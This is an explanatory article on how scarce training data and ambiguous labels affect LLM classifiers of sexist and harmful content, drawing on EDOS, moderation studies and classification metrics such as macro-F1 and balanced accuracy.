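# Representation bias in LLM classifiers of gendered and harmful content, and its effect on rare categories

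## Content classifiers, LLM judges and representation bias

A content classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one or more fixed categories, such as "sexist", "threat" or "harmless". Social media platforms use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, chatbot developers use them to screen conversations, and researchers use them to count things in collections too large to read. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work, but their accuracy varies between categories. An LLM classifier can label nearly every text correctly and still miss most examples of one kind of abuse. Often its developers had little data on that kind, so the shortage of data is the most obvious possible cause.

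Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, ran a competition to build classifiers for EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism), a dataset of 20,000 posts, and then studied the errors of the ten best systems. All ten misclassified 162 of the 4,000 test posts, and about 100 of those were sexist posts that every system labelled as not sexist. Backhanded compliments recurred among these shared misses. One post claimed that the presence of women in science and engineering proves the subjects are easy. The systems were better at detecting open insults. Explicit derogation made up 47 percent of the sexist test posts but 34 percent of the shared misses. "Animosity", the category for implicit sexism, which includes patronising compliments, made up 34 percent of the sexist posts and 41 percent of the misses.

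These misses were not consistently concentrated in the rarer categories. Threats, the smallest of the four categories, made up 9 percent of both the sexist posts and the shared misses, while animosity, the second largest, made up a larger share of the misses than of the posts. Two of the organisers reread 100 of the posts that all ten systems had misclassified and attributed 24 to mistakes by the human annotators.

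Newer models show a similar gap between explicit and implicit abuse. In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on two collections made up entirely of misogynistic texts. It caught 97 percent of an English collection with many slurs, but only 77 to 84 percent of Italian comments whose misogyny is implicit. The collections also differ in language, so wording alone may not explain the gap.

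### Three ways to make a classifier out of a language model

The input to a classifier is a text, sometimes with its context. Context can make a large difference. When Crescenzi and colleagues added the headline of the news article under which each Italian comment had appeared, the share that the model caught rose from 77 to 89 percent with an English prompt, but only from 84 to 87 percent with an Italian one. The output is a label, a list of labels, or a score between 0 and 1 for each category. If the output is a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which the classifier assigns the category.

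The quickest method is to give a model the category definitions and the text in a prompt and ask for a label, without changing the model's parameters. Changing a category only requires editing its definition in the prompt. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) used this method with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompt described hostile sexism (openly contemptuous of women) and benevolent sexism (flattering but confining), and included a speech with up to five speeches before and after it. The model had to support each flag with a verbatim quotation. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that OpenAI trained specifically to reason from any written policy a developer supplies.

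A developer who has labelled examples can instead fine-tune the model, continuing its training on those examples until it reliably writes the right label. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on more than 1.19 million examples, Generative Qwen3Guard. It is a safety filter, a classifier that screens what users send to a chatbot or what the chatbot replies. It writes a severity level (safe, controversial or unsafe), a harm category such as violence, and, for a chatbot's reply, whether the chatbot refused the request. The output is ordinary text, so other software has to extract the labels. *SalamahBench* (2026), an evaluation of Arabic models, did this by pattern matching. Prompted models need the same step, which can fail if a model strays from the requested format. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), a study of sexism in videos, reports format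 error rates of 0.07 and 0.11 for the small Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.01 for GPT-4o.

A classification head does away with written labels. As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, a vector $h$, for each token (a word or part of a word). This vector is the model's internal state at that point. The head is a small extra layer that computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

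where $W$ and $b$ hold weights learned in training and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities that sum to 1, one for each category. Stream Qwen3Guard, the sister model of the generative version, has one head for severity and another for the type of harm. It applies them token by token, so an operator can cut off a harmful reply halfway through. Adding a category to a head means adding a row to $W$ and finding examples to train it on.

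Scarce data therefore affects these classifiers in different ways. The number of labelled examples in each category matters directly for a classification head or a model fine-tuned to write labels. A prompted classifier can work without any labelled examples, but it depends on the definitions in the prompt and on what the model learned in earlier training. Some systems combine the two approaches. The winning entry on the four-category EDOS task, for example, steered Google's PaLM model with a prompt that the team had tuned on EDOS examples.

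### When the label is a measurement

An LLM judge is a prompted language model whose verdict on a text, or on another model's answer, is used as a measurement. It may be technically identical to a prompted classifier, but its output is used differently. A platform uses a classifier's output to decide whether a post stays up, while a judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones, go into a statistic.

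Khursheed and colleagues used Claude in this role to estimate how much sexism parliamentary speeches about women's political rights contained between 1809 and 2004. Claude flagged 30 percent of the 2,942 relevant speeches. In a sample of 300 that two people had also labelled, Claude flagged 39 as sexist and the annotators flagged 66. Between 77 and 86 percent of Claude's flags were correct, depending on the kind of sexism, but it found only 43 to 46 percent of what the annotators had found, so the published rates are probably too low. It missed hostile and benevolent sexism about equally often, unlike the EDOS systems, which missed implicit sexism more often than explicit sexism. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other on these flags, and they settled their differences by discussion before Claude was scored against their labels.

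Researchers also use fine-tuned classifiers to measure harmful content, and these classifiers can miss harm in one collection of texts and raise false alarms in another. Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026), in *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, scored 450,000 sentence completions by successive OpenAI models with a sexism classifier trained on EDOS and, separately, with a toxicity classifier. People then read a sample of the completions that the sexism classifier flagged but the toxicity classifier scored as clean. They found 77 percent of those from GPT-2 and 69 percent of those from GPT-3 to be demeaning or stereotyping, but none of those from GPT-4. So this disagreement mostly meant that the toxicity classifier had missed harm in the older models' output, but that the sexism classifier had raised a false alarm in GPT-4's. The percentages are rough because the sample held only 62 completions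 across all generations, but the contrast is large.

### Tasks, and how to count the errors

A binary task has two answers, such as sexist or not sexist. In a multi-category task, the classifier must choose exactly one of several categories, such as the four types of sexism in EDOS. A multi-label task allows any number of labels, including none. The parliamentary study treated hostile and benevolent sexism as a multi-label task, and 212 of the 886 speeches that Claude flagged carried both labels. In a single-choice format, Claude would have had to drop one of the two labels for each of those 212 speeches.

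Categories of harmful content overlap. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, treats toxicity, harassment, offensive language and bias as dimensions that one text can combine. When a task allows only one answer, some errors come from unclear boundaries between categories. *Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025) prompted several models to sort comments from the programming site GitHub into twelve categories. The best model classified more than 60 percent of the "damning" and "dismissing" comments correctly but misclassified more than 70 percent of the "discredit" ones, and the study lists the overlap among these three categories as one source of difficulty.

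A confusion matrix shows which categories a classifier mistakes for which others. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 posts sorted by a multi-category classifier. Each row is a true category, and each column is the category the classifier assigned.

| True category | Assigned: harmless | Assigned: open insult | Assigned: patronising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 880 | 16 | 4 | 900 |
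| Open insult | 10 | 68 | 2 | 80 |
| Patronising | 12 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 902 | 86 | 12 | 1,000 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal and add up to 954, so the classifier is right 95.4 percent of the time. Precision is the share of texts assigned to a category that belong there, calculated down the category's column. For patronising posts it is 6 out of 12, or 0.50. Recall is the share of texts belonging to a category that the classifier finds, calculated along the category's row. For patronising posts it is 6 out of 20, or 0.30. Open insults have a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.85. A false negative for a category is a text that belongs to it but is assigned to another, and a false positive is a text assigned to it that doesn't belong.

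F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F1 score is 0.82 for open insults and 0.375 for patronising posts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. This prevents a classifier from scoring well by labelling all 1,000 posts patronising, which would give it a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.02. The ordinary average of those is 0.51, but the F1 is 0.04.

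When Claude sorted the parliamentary speeches by their stance on women's political rights, it agreed with the human labels 83 percent of the time. But for speeches that argued both for and against, which made up 13 of the 300 in the sample, precision was 0.40, recall 0.15 and F1 0.22. Claude found only two of these 13 speeches, and finding one more would have raised recall to 0.23, so scores for rare categories are unstable as well as low. Scores also fall when categories are finer. In the EDOS competition, the best macro-F1 (the plain average of the F1 scores of all categories) was 0.87 for sexist or not, 0.73 for four types of sexism and 0.56 for eleven.

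Each of these scores depends on the threshold for harm and on what the test contains. On the chatbot prompts in ToxicChat, the largest Generative Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 68.9 (out of 100) if its "controversial" verdicts count as unsafe and 82.8 if they count as safe. On Aegis, another set of prompts, the order flips, with 91.4 if they count as unsafe and 76.0 if they count as safe. The classifier is the same in both tests, and only the definition of harm differs. Every text in Crescenzi and colleagues' two collections was misogynistic, so they could report only recall, and a model that labelled everything misogynistic would have scored perfectly.

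### Representation bias and its two kinds

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) says that representation bias occurs when the sample used to develop a model under-represents some part of the population and the model then fails to generalise well to part of the population it is used on. Both conditions must hold, so a group's small share of the data is not representation bias if the classifier still performs well on that group.

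Suresh and Guttag describe three origins of representation bias. Developers may collect data from the wrong population, as when they train a model on current or thirty-year-old data from Boston and use it in Indianapolis. They may sample the right population unevenly. They may also sample it perfectly but have too little data on a small group, such as pregnant people, who might make up 5 percent of a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40. An earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), states this formally. Training aims to find the function $f$ that minimises the average loss $E_{(x,y)\sim\hat{P}}[J(f(x),y)]$, where $x$ is an input, $y$ its label, $J$ the penalty for a wrong answer and $\hat{P}$ the distribution of the training data. Even when $\hat{P}$ equals the true distribution, $f$ is less certain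 where there are few examples. A representative sample of online posts would therefore give a classifier very few threats to learn from.

A category's share of a dataset is different from its number of examples. A 1 percent share is 30 examples in a dataset of 3,000 and 10,000 in a dataset of a million. *Shedding light on underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in machine learning* (2023) distinguishes a dataset that is too small overall but correctly proportioned from one in which some sub-populations have far fewer examples than others.

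The 2019 paper also notes that the thin region can lie in the inputs, in the labels or in both, which helps distinguish two shortages that people often confuse. A dataset can have too few examples of a category, such as threats or backhanded compliments, whoever the target is. It can also have too few texts by or about a group of people who share an identity, whatever the label. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) gives an example of the group shortage, since most research on gender bias in language models compares only men and women and leaves out non-binary people. Too few examples of a category tend to lower recall for that label across all groups. With too few texts about a group, average recall for "threat" can be high while recall for threats against that group is poor. A dataset with many threats may have hardly any against non-binary people, and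 adding more threats against women would not fill that gap.

More data does not fix every failure, as two hypothetical cases in the 2021 paper show. In the first, a medical researcher finds that a model misses heart attacks in women, adds records of women who had them, and the model improves. In the second, a colleague finds that a hiring model rates women poorly and adds data on more women, but nothing changes because the labels are human ratings that were already skewed. Suresh and Guttag call the second problem measurement bias. Sexism datasets can have the same problem. If annotators regularly mark patronising compliments as harmless, a model trained on another thousand posts labelled the same way will learn the same mistake.

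### Who bears the errors

A false negative leaves abuse in place, which harms the people it targets. A false positive removes or hides something harmless, which harms whoever wrote it. Lowering the threshold for a category usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives, so the choice of threshold affects how much harm each group suffers.

Moderation services can miss hate speech against a group and also wrongly flag harmless content about the same group. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All five let through too much implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. They also too often flagged harmless content about LGBTQIA+, Black, Jewish and Muslim people, slurs that groups had reclaimed, and counter-speech, which responds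 to hate and often repeats its words.

Classifiers also wrongly flag counter-speech against sexism. Kirk and colleagues found it among the harmless posts that all ten leading EDOS systems labelled sexist. Dutta and Banducci (2025), in *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, tested five open models of at most 8 billion parameters on tweets about women in the British Parliament and found that the models often labelled objections to sexism as harmful, particularly around heated political events. However, when three annotators split two to one on a tweet, the study unusually used the minority label as the reference, so some of the models' apparent errors matched the majority's label.

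## Why training data hold few examples of some categories

Most kinds of harmful text are rare in the sources from which datasets are built. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built a moderation classifier for the traffic on its own models. Self-harm appeared in 0.04 percent of the sampled user prompts, and hateful threats in 0.017 percent. At that rate, annotators would have to read about 5.9 million random prompts to find 1,000 hateful threats.

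### Prevalence on social media

Kirk and colleagues cite an estimate that abuse could make up as little as 0.1 or 1 percent of social media posts, and sexism is only part of that abuse.

For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labeled a random sample of 30,000 tweets in each of eight languages. The samples came from the 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. On average, 0.29 percent of the tweets were hateful, and 0.025 percent were violent hate, which means direct threats or calls for physical harm. At these rates, a sample of 30,000 contains about 87 hateful tweets and seven or eight violent ones.

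The measured share of hate depends on how a study defines it. *HateDay* (2024), an earlier study led by Tonneau that covered the same day, put the average at 0.7 percent, with 0.2 percent in Kenya and 1.7 percent in India. It counted attacks on political groups, which made up 66 percent of the hate in German. The 2026 study followed Twitter's policy, which covers race, religion, gender and similar traits but not politics. This probably explains part of the difference. Prevalence also varies by platform. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) analysed 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated network. A lexicon of hateful terms flagged 3.7 million of them, or about 3 percent. Lexicon matching produces different errors from human reading, so the Parler figure is only roughly comparable with the Twitter ones.

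Tonneau and colleagues estimate that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets that day in the eight languages, 11,000 of them violent. That is enough violent hate to train a classifier on, but a developer has to find it among roughly 100 million other tweets.

### What each search method misses

Developers usually search for content that is likely to be harmful rather than labeling only a random sample, because nearly all of a random sample would be harmless. The search method affects which forms of harm end up in the dataset.

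A keyword search collects posts that contain slurs or other listed words. It finds open insults easily but misses most patronising compliments, which may contain no hostile words. For this reason, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, did not search for slurs. They looked for YouTube videos on subjects that tend to start arguments about gender, such as divorce, inheritance and harassment, and collected 77,603 comments under 68 videos in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Searching by subject also means that the harmless comments come from the same discussions as the sexist ones, so a classifier can't succeed just by recognising the subject.

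Researchers can also collect posts from forums known for abuse, which brings in subtle posts that no keyword would match. But these posts share the forum's jargon and usual subjects, so a classifier trained on them may fail to recognise a condescending remark made elsewhere. Another option is to collect posts from users with a history of abuse, but Kirk and colleagues ruled this out on privacy grounds.

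An existing classifier can rank posts so that annotators read the most suspicious ones first, but the new dataset then misses the kinds of posts that the old classifier misses. Tonneau and colleagues ranked tweets with the best available classifier for each language and found about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2 percent. Ranking saves annotators a lot of work, but a dataset drawn only from those top tweets would leave out the other half of the hateful tweets, which are probably the hardest to recognise. Bazaid and Zubiaga pre-screened their comments with Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 16.8 percent as sexist. They oversampled the flagged comments but took more than half of their sample from the rest, so that the dataset would also include sexism that the model had missed.

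Using public datasets doesn't solve the problem either. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on them did badly on OpenAI's traffic. The public texts were mostly short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, while the prompts in OpenAI's traffic were much longer and often contained worked examples. Public datasets for self-harm and extremely graphic violence were hard to find.

### Building EDOS

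The organisers of the EDOS competition combined several of these methods. They took 34 million posts from Gab, a network popular with the far right, and 42 million comments from 24 Reddit forums hostile to feminism. The forums belonged to four communities: incels, "Men Going Their Own Way", men's rights activists and pick-up artists. The team had listed 81 such forums but kept only those with at least 100,000 comments, so that the jargon of small forums would not dominate. From this material they drew a random pool of a million posts for each platform, with equal numbers from the four Reddit communities. They then chose 10,000 posts from each pool in six ways:

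- 1,000 posts with a sexist keyword
- 1,000 posts with a sexist keyword and a topical word such as "she" or "girl"
- 1,000 posts spread evenly over the range of toxicity scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier
- 1,000 posts spread evenly over the scores of a sexism classifier that the team had trained on seven older datasets
- 1,000 posts on which those two classifiers disagreed strongly, by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1
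- 5,000 posts chosen by combining topical words with other Perspective scores, such as "identity attack"

The evenly spread samples matter for subtle sexism because they include posts that a classifier rated as harmless. But half the dataset comes from the last method, which still relies on a topical word and an existing classifier.

Nineteen trained annotators, who all identify as women, labelled the posts after passing a difficult test on 200 examples. Three of them read each post. A team of four experts made the final decision when the three disagreed on whether a post was sexist, or when each chose a different category or subcategory.

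The search raised the share of sexist posts to 24 percent, far above any estimate for ordinary traffic. The table gives the number of training examples in each of the eleven subcategories. Its last column, from *Explaining Matters* (Khan, Jhumka and Pergola, 2025), gives how often all three annotators chose the same subcategory. That column covers all 4,854 sexist posts in EDOS, including those held back for development and testing.

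| Category | Subcategory | Training examples | Share of sexist training posts | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Threats of harm | 56 | 1.6% | 16.2% |
| Threats | Incitement and encouragement of harm | 254 | 7.5% | 19.8% |
| Derogation | Descriptive attacks | 717 | 21.1% | 17.9% |
| Derogation | Aggressive and emotive attacks | 673 | 19.8% | 16.5% |
| Derogation | Dehumanising attacks and sexual objectification | 200 | 5.9% | 13.9% |
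| Animosity | Casual use of gendered slurs and insults | 637 | 18.7% | 28.9% |
| Animosity | Gender stereotypes and "immutable" differences | 417 | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| Animosity | Backhanded compliments | 64 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Animosity | Condescending explanations | 47 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Prejudiced discussion | Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 75 | 2.2% | 8.4% |
| Prejudiced discussion | Supporting systemic discrimination | 258 | 7.6% | 9.8% |

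Dividing the same posts into more categories leaves fewer examples in some of them. The training set holds 14,000 posts, of which 3,398 are sexist. When the sexist posts are divided into four categories, the smallest is threats, with 310 examples (2.2 percent of the training set), and when they are divided into eleven, the smallest is condescending explanations, with 47 (0.3 percent). Slurs and stereotypes account for 1,054 of the 1,165 examples of animosity, which leaves 111 for its other subcategories. The test set is smaller and has only 14 condescending explanations and 16 threats of harm.

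Kirk and colleagues decided not to even out these numbers. They reason that types of sexism occur at very different rates online, so any classifier will have to handle label skew, a very unequal distribution of examples over the categories. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell whether a classifier confuses two subcategories because of the skew or because the two are really similar.

The search used to build EDOS may have favoured some types of sexism over others, so the dataset may not reproduce the rates found online, which would weaken their argument. Two of the six search methods look for sexist keywords, which probably added to the 637 casual slurs. Threats make up 9 percent of the sexist posts, which may be closer to the real rate. In the Twitter study, violent hate made up about 9 percent of all hate if every language counts equally, and about 5 percent if languages are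 weighted by their volume of tweets. This is only a rough check because the definitions of threats and violent hate differ.

### Rare categories and ambiguous ones

After a post is found, annotators still have to recognise which category it belongs to. Agreement figures from Khan and colleagues show how uncertain this step is for EDOS. None of the 91 backhanded compliments had a unanimous label, and for 79 percent of them the three annotators chose three different labels, which left the decision to the experts. The final label differed from all three annotators' labels for 34 of the 91 backhanded compliments, compared with only 37 of the 910 casual slurs. The few training examples of backhanded compliments therefore depend heavily on the judgement of four people.

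Smaller subcategories tend to have lower agreement, but rarity doesn't fully explain disagreement. Across the eleven subcategories, the rank correlation between size and unanimity is about 0.6, where 1 would mean that the two orders match exactly. Stereotypes are the fourth most common subcategory, with 596 posts, yet only 6.8 percent of them had unanimous labels. Threats of harm are much rarer, with 80 posts, but 16.2 percent had unanimous labels, close to the share for descriptive attacks, the largest subcategory. A developer who collected more threats would therefore get somewhat clearer posts than one who collected more stereotypes, most of which annotators wouldn't agree on.

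Violent hate on Twitter is a better example of a category that is rare but not especially ambiguous. When two annotators sorted hateful tweets into violent and non-violent, their agreement averaged 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower on the more common question of whether a tweet was hateful, merely offensive or neutral, averaging 0.47 among three annotators on a similar scale.

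Finer categories may cause annotators to disagree. *Divided by discipline?* (2024), a review of research on online sexism and misogyny, warns that a large number of categories can affect agreement because annotators differ in experience and values. Markov and colleagues, however, found that subcategories reduced disagreement at OpenAI. Their subcategories were mostly levels of severity, such as a derogatory stereotype as opposed to a call for violence, and the team met regularly to settle borderline cases. EDOS instead separates types of sexism that can look alike. A negative generalisation about women's abilities is a descriptive attack, while a claim about natural differences between the sexes is a stereotype, and many posts contain both.

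Annotators can also agree on most texts while labeling a rare category unreliably. Tonneau and colleagues asked annotators to mark scams as well as hate. The annotators gave the same answer for more than 97 percent of tweets, but kappa was only 0.25, because most of the agreement was on tweets that were obviously not scams. OpenAI had the same difficulty when it audited its labels. A random audit included so few harmful texts that the annotators looked accurate however they labeled them. For each category, the auditors therefore drew 10 texts that annotators had assigned to it and 10 that the classifier rated as likely to belong to it, and calculated an F1 score for the annotators.

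### How the choice of annotators changes the count

The size of a category also depends on who labels the posts. In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) had 43 British crowd workers relabel posts from EDOS and an older misogyny dataset. By majority vote, the workers labelled 406 of 1,200 EDOS posts sexist, compared with 299 in the original labels. In the misogyny dataset, the count rose from 47 to 97 out of 400.

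The workers also answered questionnaires about their attitudes. Those who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for tradition and authority, were more likely to call a post sexist. Those with a high tolerance for social hierarchy, or with strong resentment of women's demands for equality, were less likely to do so. Men seemed more likely than women to label a post sexist, but the difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. These results need caution because the workers agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict, and because the effect of authoritarianism appeared among people with high scores but was not significant among those with very high scores. The study gives some reason to record annotators' attitudes, but it can't show whether EDOS would have been different if its annotators had included men.

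Careful annotators also disagree. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave every comment to three native speakers of its dialect, and the three disagreed on 34 percent of the comments. One Moroccan annotator labeled 33 percent of the comments sexist, while another labeled 55 percent of the same comments sexist. All annotators scored at least 95 percent on a set of clear test cases, so they probably drew the line in different places rather than labeling carelessly. A majority vote hides this disagreement. Only one of the three annotators saw sexism in 16 percent of all comments, and a classifier trained on the majority label learns that those comments are harmless.

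The range is even wider in EXIST, a dataset in which six people labelled each tweet for sexism. According to *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026), the share of tweets that an annotator called sexist ranged from 10.5 to 93 percent across the 348 annotators of the English tweets. However, each team of six labelled a different batch of about 57 tweets, so some of that range comes from differences between the batches.

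The ambiguity remains when a language model does the annotation. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared the labels of three LLMs with those of human annotators on four tasks. Disagreement among the human annotators was the best predictor of how often a model agreed with them, ahead of their demographics.

### What pretraining filters remove

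A prompted classifier relies on what its model learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses huge amounts of web text. Many developers filter that text to remove toxic or sexual material. This filtering could leave too few examples of text about certain groups and of the abuse that a classifier later has to recognise.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over English web pages and counted the mentions of well-known people that each filter removed. A list of mostly sexual words, which Google researchers had used to clean the C4 corpus, removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men. A toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus removed 0.9 percent and 0.3 percent of these mentions, respectively. Among Western women, the filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors, although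 this was not one of the most common occupations in the unfiltered text.

These differences are consistent but have little effect on women's overall share of mentions, which was 21.5 percent before any filtering and 21.2 percent after the word list was applied. Quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source, remove far more text and raise women's share. One that favours pages resembling popular Reddit links removed 45 percent of the mentions of Western men and 33 percent of those of Western women, raising women's share to 24.7 percent. Most of the shortage of text about women in this sample therefore existed before the filters ran.

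Filtering may have a more serious effect on smaller groups. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) cites evidence that blocking pornographic text also removes text associated with LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had flagged. The word list from C4 flagged 77 percent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61 percent of the sentences that mentioned women and 47 percent of those that mentioned men. Because the set included only sentences that had triggered a filter, these percentages are not the shares of all such text that a developer would lose. A list of slurs flagged a smaller share of the transgender mentions (3.5 percent) than of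 the cisgender ones (5.7 percent) because it contained no vocabulary specific to transgender people.

Much of what the filters remove seems to be harmless. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the content that the filters flagged, though the sample deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed. A filtered corpus can also still contain plenty of abuse for a model to learn from. The quality filter that favours popular Reddit links kept 55 percent of all sentences but 69 percent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

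There is less evidence on whether filtering weakens later detection. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite an experiment by Longpre and colleagues (2024), in which removing toxic text from the pretraining data made models worse at classifying toxicity, but do not give the size of the effect. Google took another approach with PaLM 2, adding tags based on toxicity scores to part of the training text. Outsiders cannot check what the developers of many widely used models removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that some, including those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, describe no filter for harmful text.

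## Measuring performance category by category

Hateful threats made up 0.017 percent of the prompts that OpenAI sampled from its own traffic. A program that labelled every prompt harmless would be right about whether a prompt was a hateful threat 99.983 percent of the time, but it would never find one. When one category is much more common than the others, accuracy, the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly, mostly reflects performance on that category. Kirk and colleagues scored a baseline that labels every EDOS post as not sexist. Its accuracy is 76 percent because 76 percent of the test posts are not sexist, but its macro-F1 is 0.43.

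The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) points out that the Act doesn't define the term, so each platform can choose the figure that makes it look best. The paper argues for precision and recall, because a single summary figure can't show whether a platform removes too much or too little.

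### Comparing the scores on EDOS

The EDOS test set has 970 sexist posts in eleven subcategories. The four rarest, with 69 posts in total, are condescending explanations (14), threats of harm (16), backhanded compliments (18) and support for the mistreatment of individual women (21). A classifier that labelled all 69 as descriptive attacks, the largest subcategory, and got the other 901 right would have an accuracy of 92.9 percent. A second classifier that made 69 errors, all by labelling descriptive attacks as gender stereotypes, would have the same accuracy, but it would still correctly label two thirds of the descriptive attacks and every post in the other ten subcategories.

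The table gives the usual summary scores for both. The formulas follow *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024). There are $N$ texts and $K$ categories, and $n_k$ texts belong to category $k$. $TP_k$, $FP_k$ and $FN_k$ are the category's true positives (texts correctly assigned to it), false positives and false negatives, and $R_k$ and $F_{1,k}$ are its recall and F1. In the formula for the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), $a$ is the accuracy, $p_k$ is the share of texts that belong to category $k$, and $b_k$ is the share that the classifier assigns to it.

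| Score | Formula | Misses the four rarest | Confuses two common ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $\sum_k TP_k / N$ | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| Micro-F1 | $2\sum_k TP_k / (2\sum_k TP_k + \sum_k FP_k + \sum_k FN_k)$ | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| Weighted F1 | $\sum_k (n_k/N)\, F_{1,k}$ | 0.898 | 0.930 |
| MCC | $(a - \sum_k p_k b_k) / \sqrt{(1-\sum_k p_k^2)(1-\sum_k b_k^2)}$ | 0.919 | 0.922 |
| Balanced accuracy | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k R_k$ | 0.636 | 0.969 |
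| Macro-F1 | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k F_{1,k}$ | 0.623 | 0.961 |

Micro-F1 pools the errors of all categories before calculating a single F1. When each item is assigned exactly one category, micro-F1 equals accuracy, because every error is a false negative for one category and a false positive for another. In a multi-label task the two can differ, but common labels still dominate the result.

Weighted F1 counts each category in proportion to its size, so the four rarest subcategories together make up 7 percent of the weight. An additional error can even raise the score. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy.

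The MCC measures the correlation between true and assigned labels, with 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. Researchers often choose it for skewed data, but the two classifiers here have nearly the same MCC. The metric subtracts the agreement expected by chance and does not give small categories the same weight as large ones.

Balanced accuracy weights every category equally because it is the average of their recalls. It also stays the same when a category's share of the test set changes, as long as the recall for each category does not change. None of the other scores in the table has this property. However, balanced accuracy ignores precision. A detector of hateful threats with 90 percent recall that wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else has a balanced accuracy of 94.5 percent, but nearly all its flags would be wrong in OpenAI's traffic.

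Macro-F1 takes account of both precision and recall, and it clearly shows the first classifier's weakness. That classifier could score at most 7/11, or about 0.64, and only if it confused the four rare subcategories with one another instead of lowering the precision of a common one. But even a score of 0.62 would have beaten the winning entry in the eleven-way EDOS task, which scored 0.56, and a reader who saw only the 0.62 would not learn that the classifier never finds a threat of harm. A classifier with mediocre results in all eleven subcategories could have the same macro-F1, so a report also needs the scores for individual categories. Where there are too many to list, Opitz suggests reporting how much they vary.

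The area under the precision-recall curve requires a score for each text, because it covers every possible threshold. If $P_i$ and $R_i$ are the precision and recall at the $i$-th threshold, counting down from the highest, the area for one category is approximately

$$\sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\,P_i$$

The area under the precision-recall curve summarises performance across all thresholds, including ones nobody will use, so it can hide poor performance at the operator's actual setting. It also depends on prevalence. Ranking the 970 sexist posts at random would give an area of about 0.21 for descriptive attacks and 0.014 for condescending explanations, so an area of 0.2 is about chance level for the first category but well above it for the second. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) add in *Balanced Accuracy* that the curve is very uncertain on small test sets. The curve also cannot be drawn for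 a prompted classifier that writes only a label, because there are no scores to rank the posts by.

### Two formulas with one name

Researchers use the name macro-F1 for two different calculations, as Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, showed. One averages the F1 scores of the categories, as in the table above. The other first averages precision and recall over the categories, giving $\bar{P}$ and $\bar{R}$, and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages:

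$$\frac{2\bar{P}\bar{R}}{\bar{P}+\bar{R}}$$

Macro-F1 can be computed by averaging the F1 scores of all categories, or by averaging their precision and recall first and computing F1 from those two averages. The second version is never lower than the first and can be up to 0.5 higher. In one example, a classifier sorts 10,200 texts into two categories. It gets 100 texts of each category right and assigns the other 10,000, which all belong to the common category, to the rare one, so it is right 2 percent of the time. The rare category has a precision of 0.01 and a recall of 1, and the common category has the reverse. Both F1 scores are therefore 0.02, and so is their average. But average precision and average recall are both 0.505, so the second version of macro-F1 is also 0.505.

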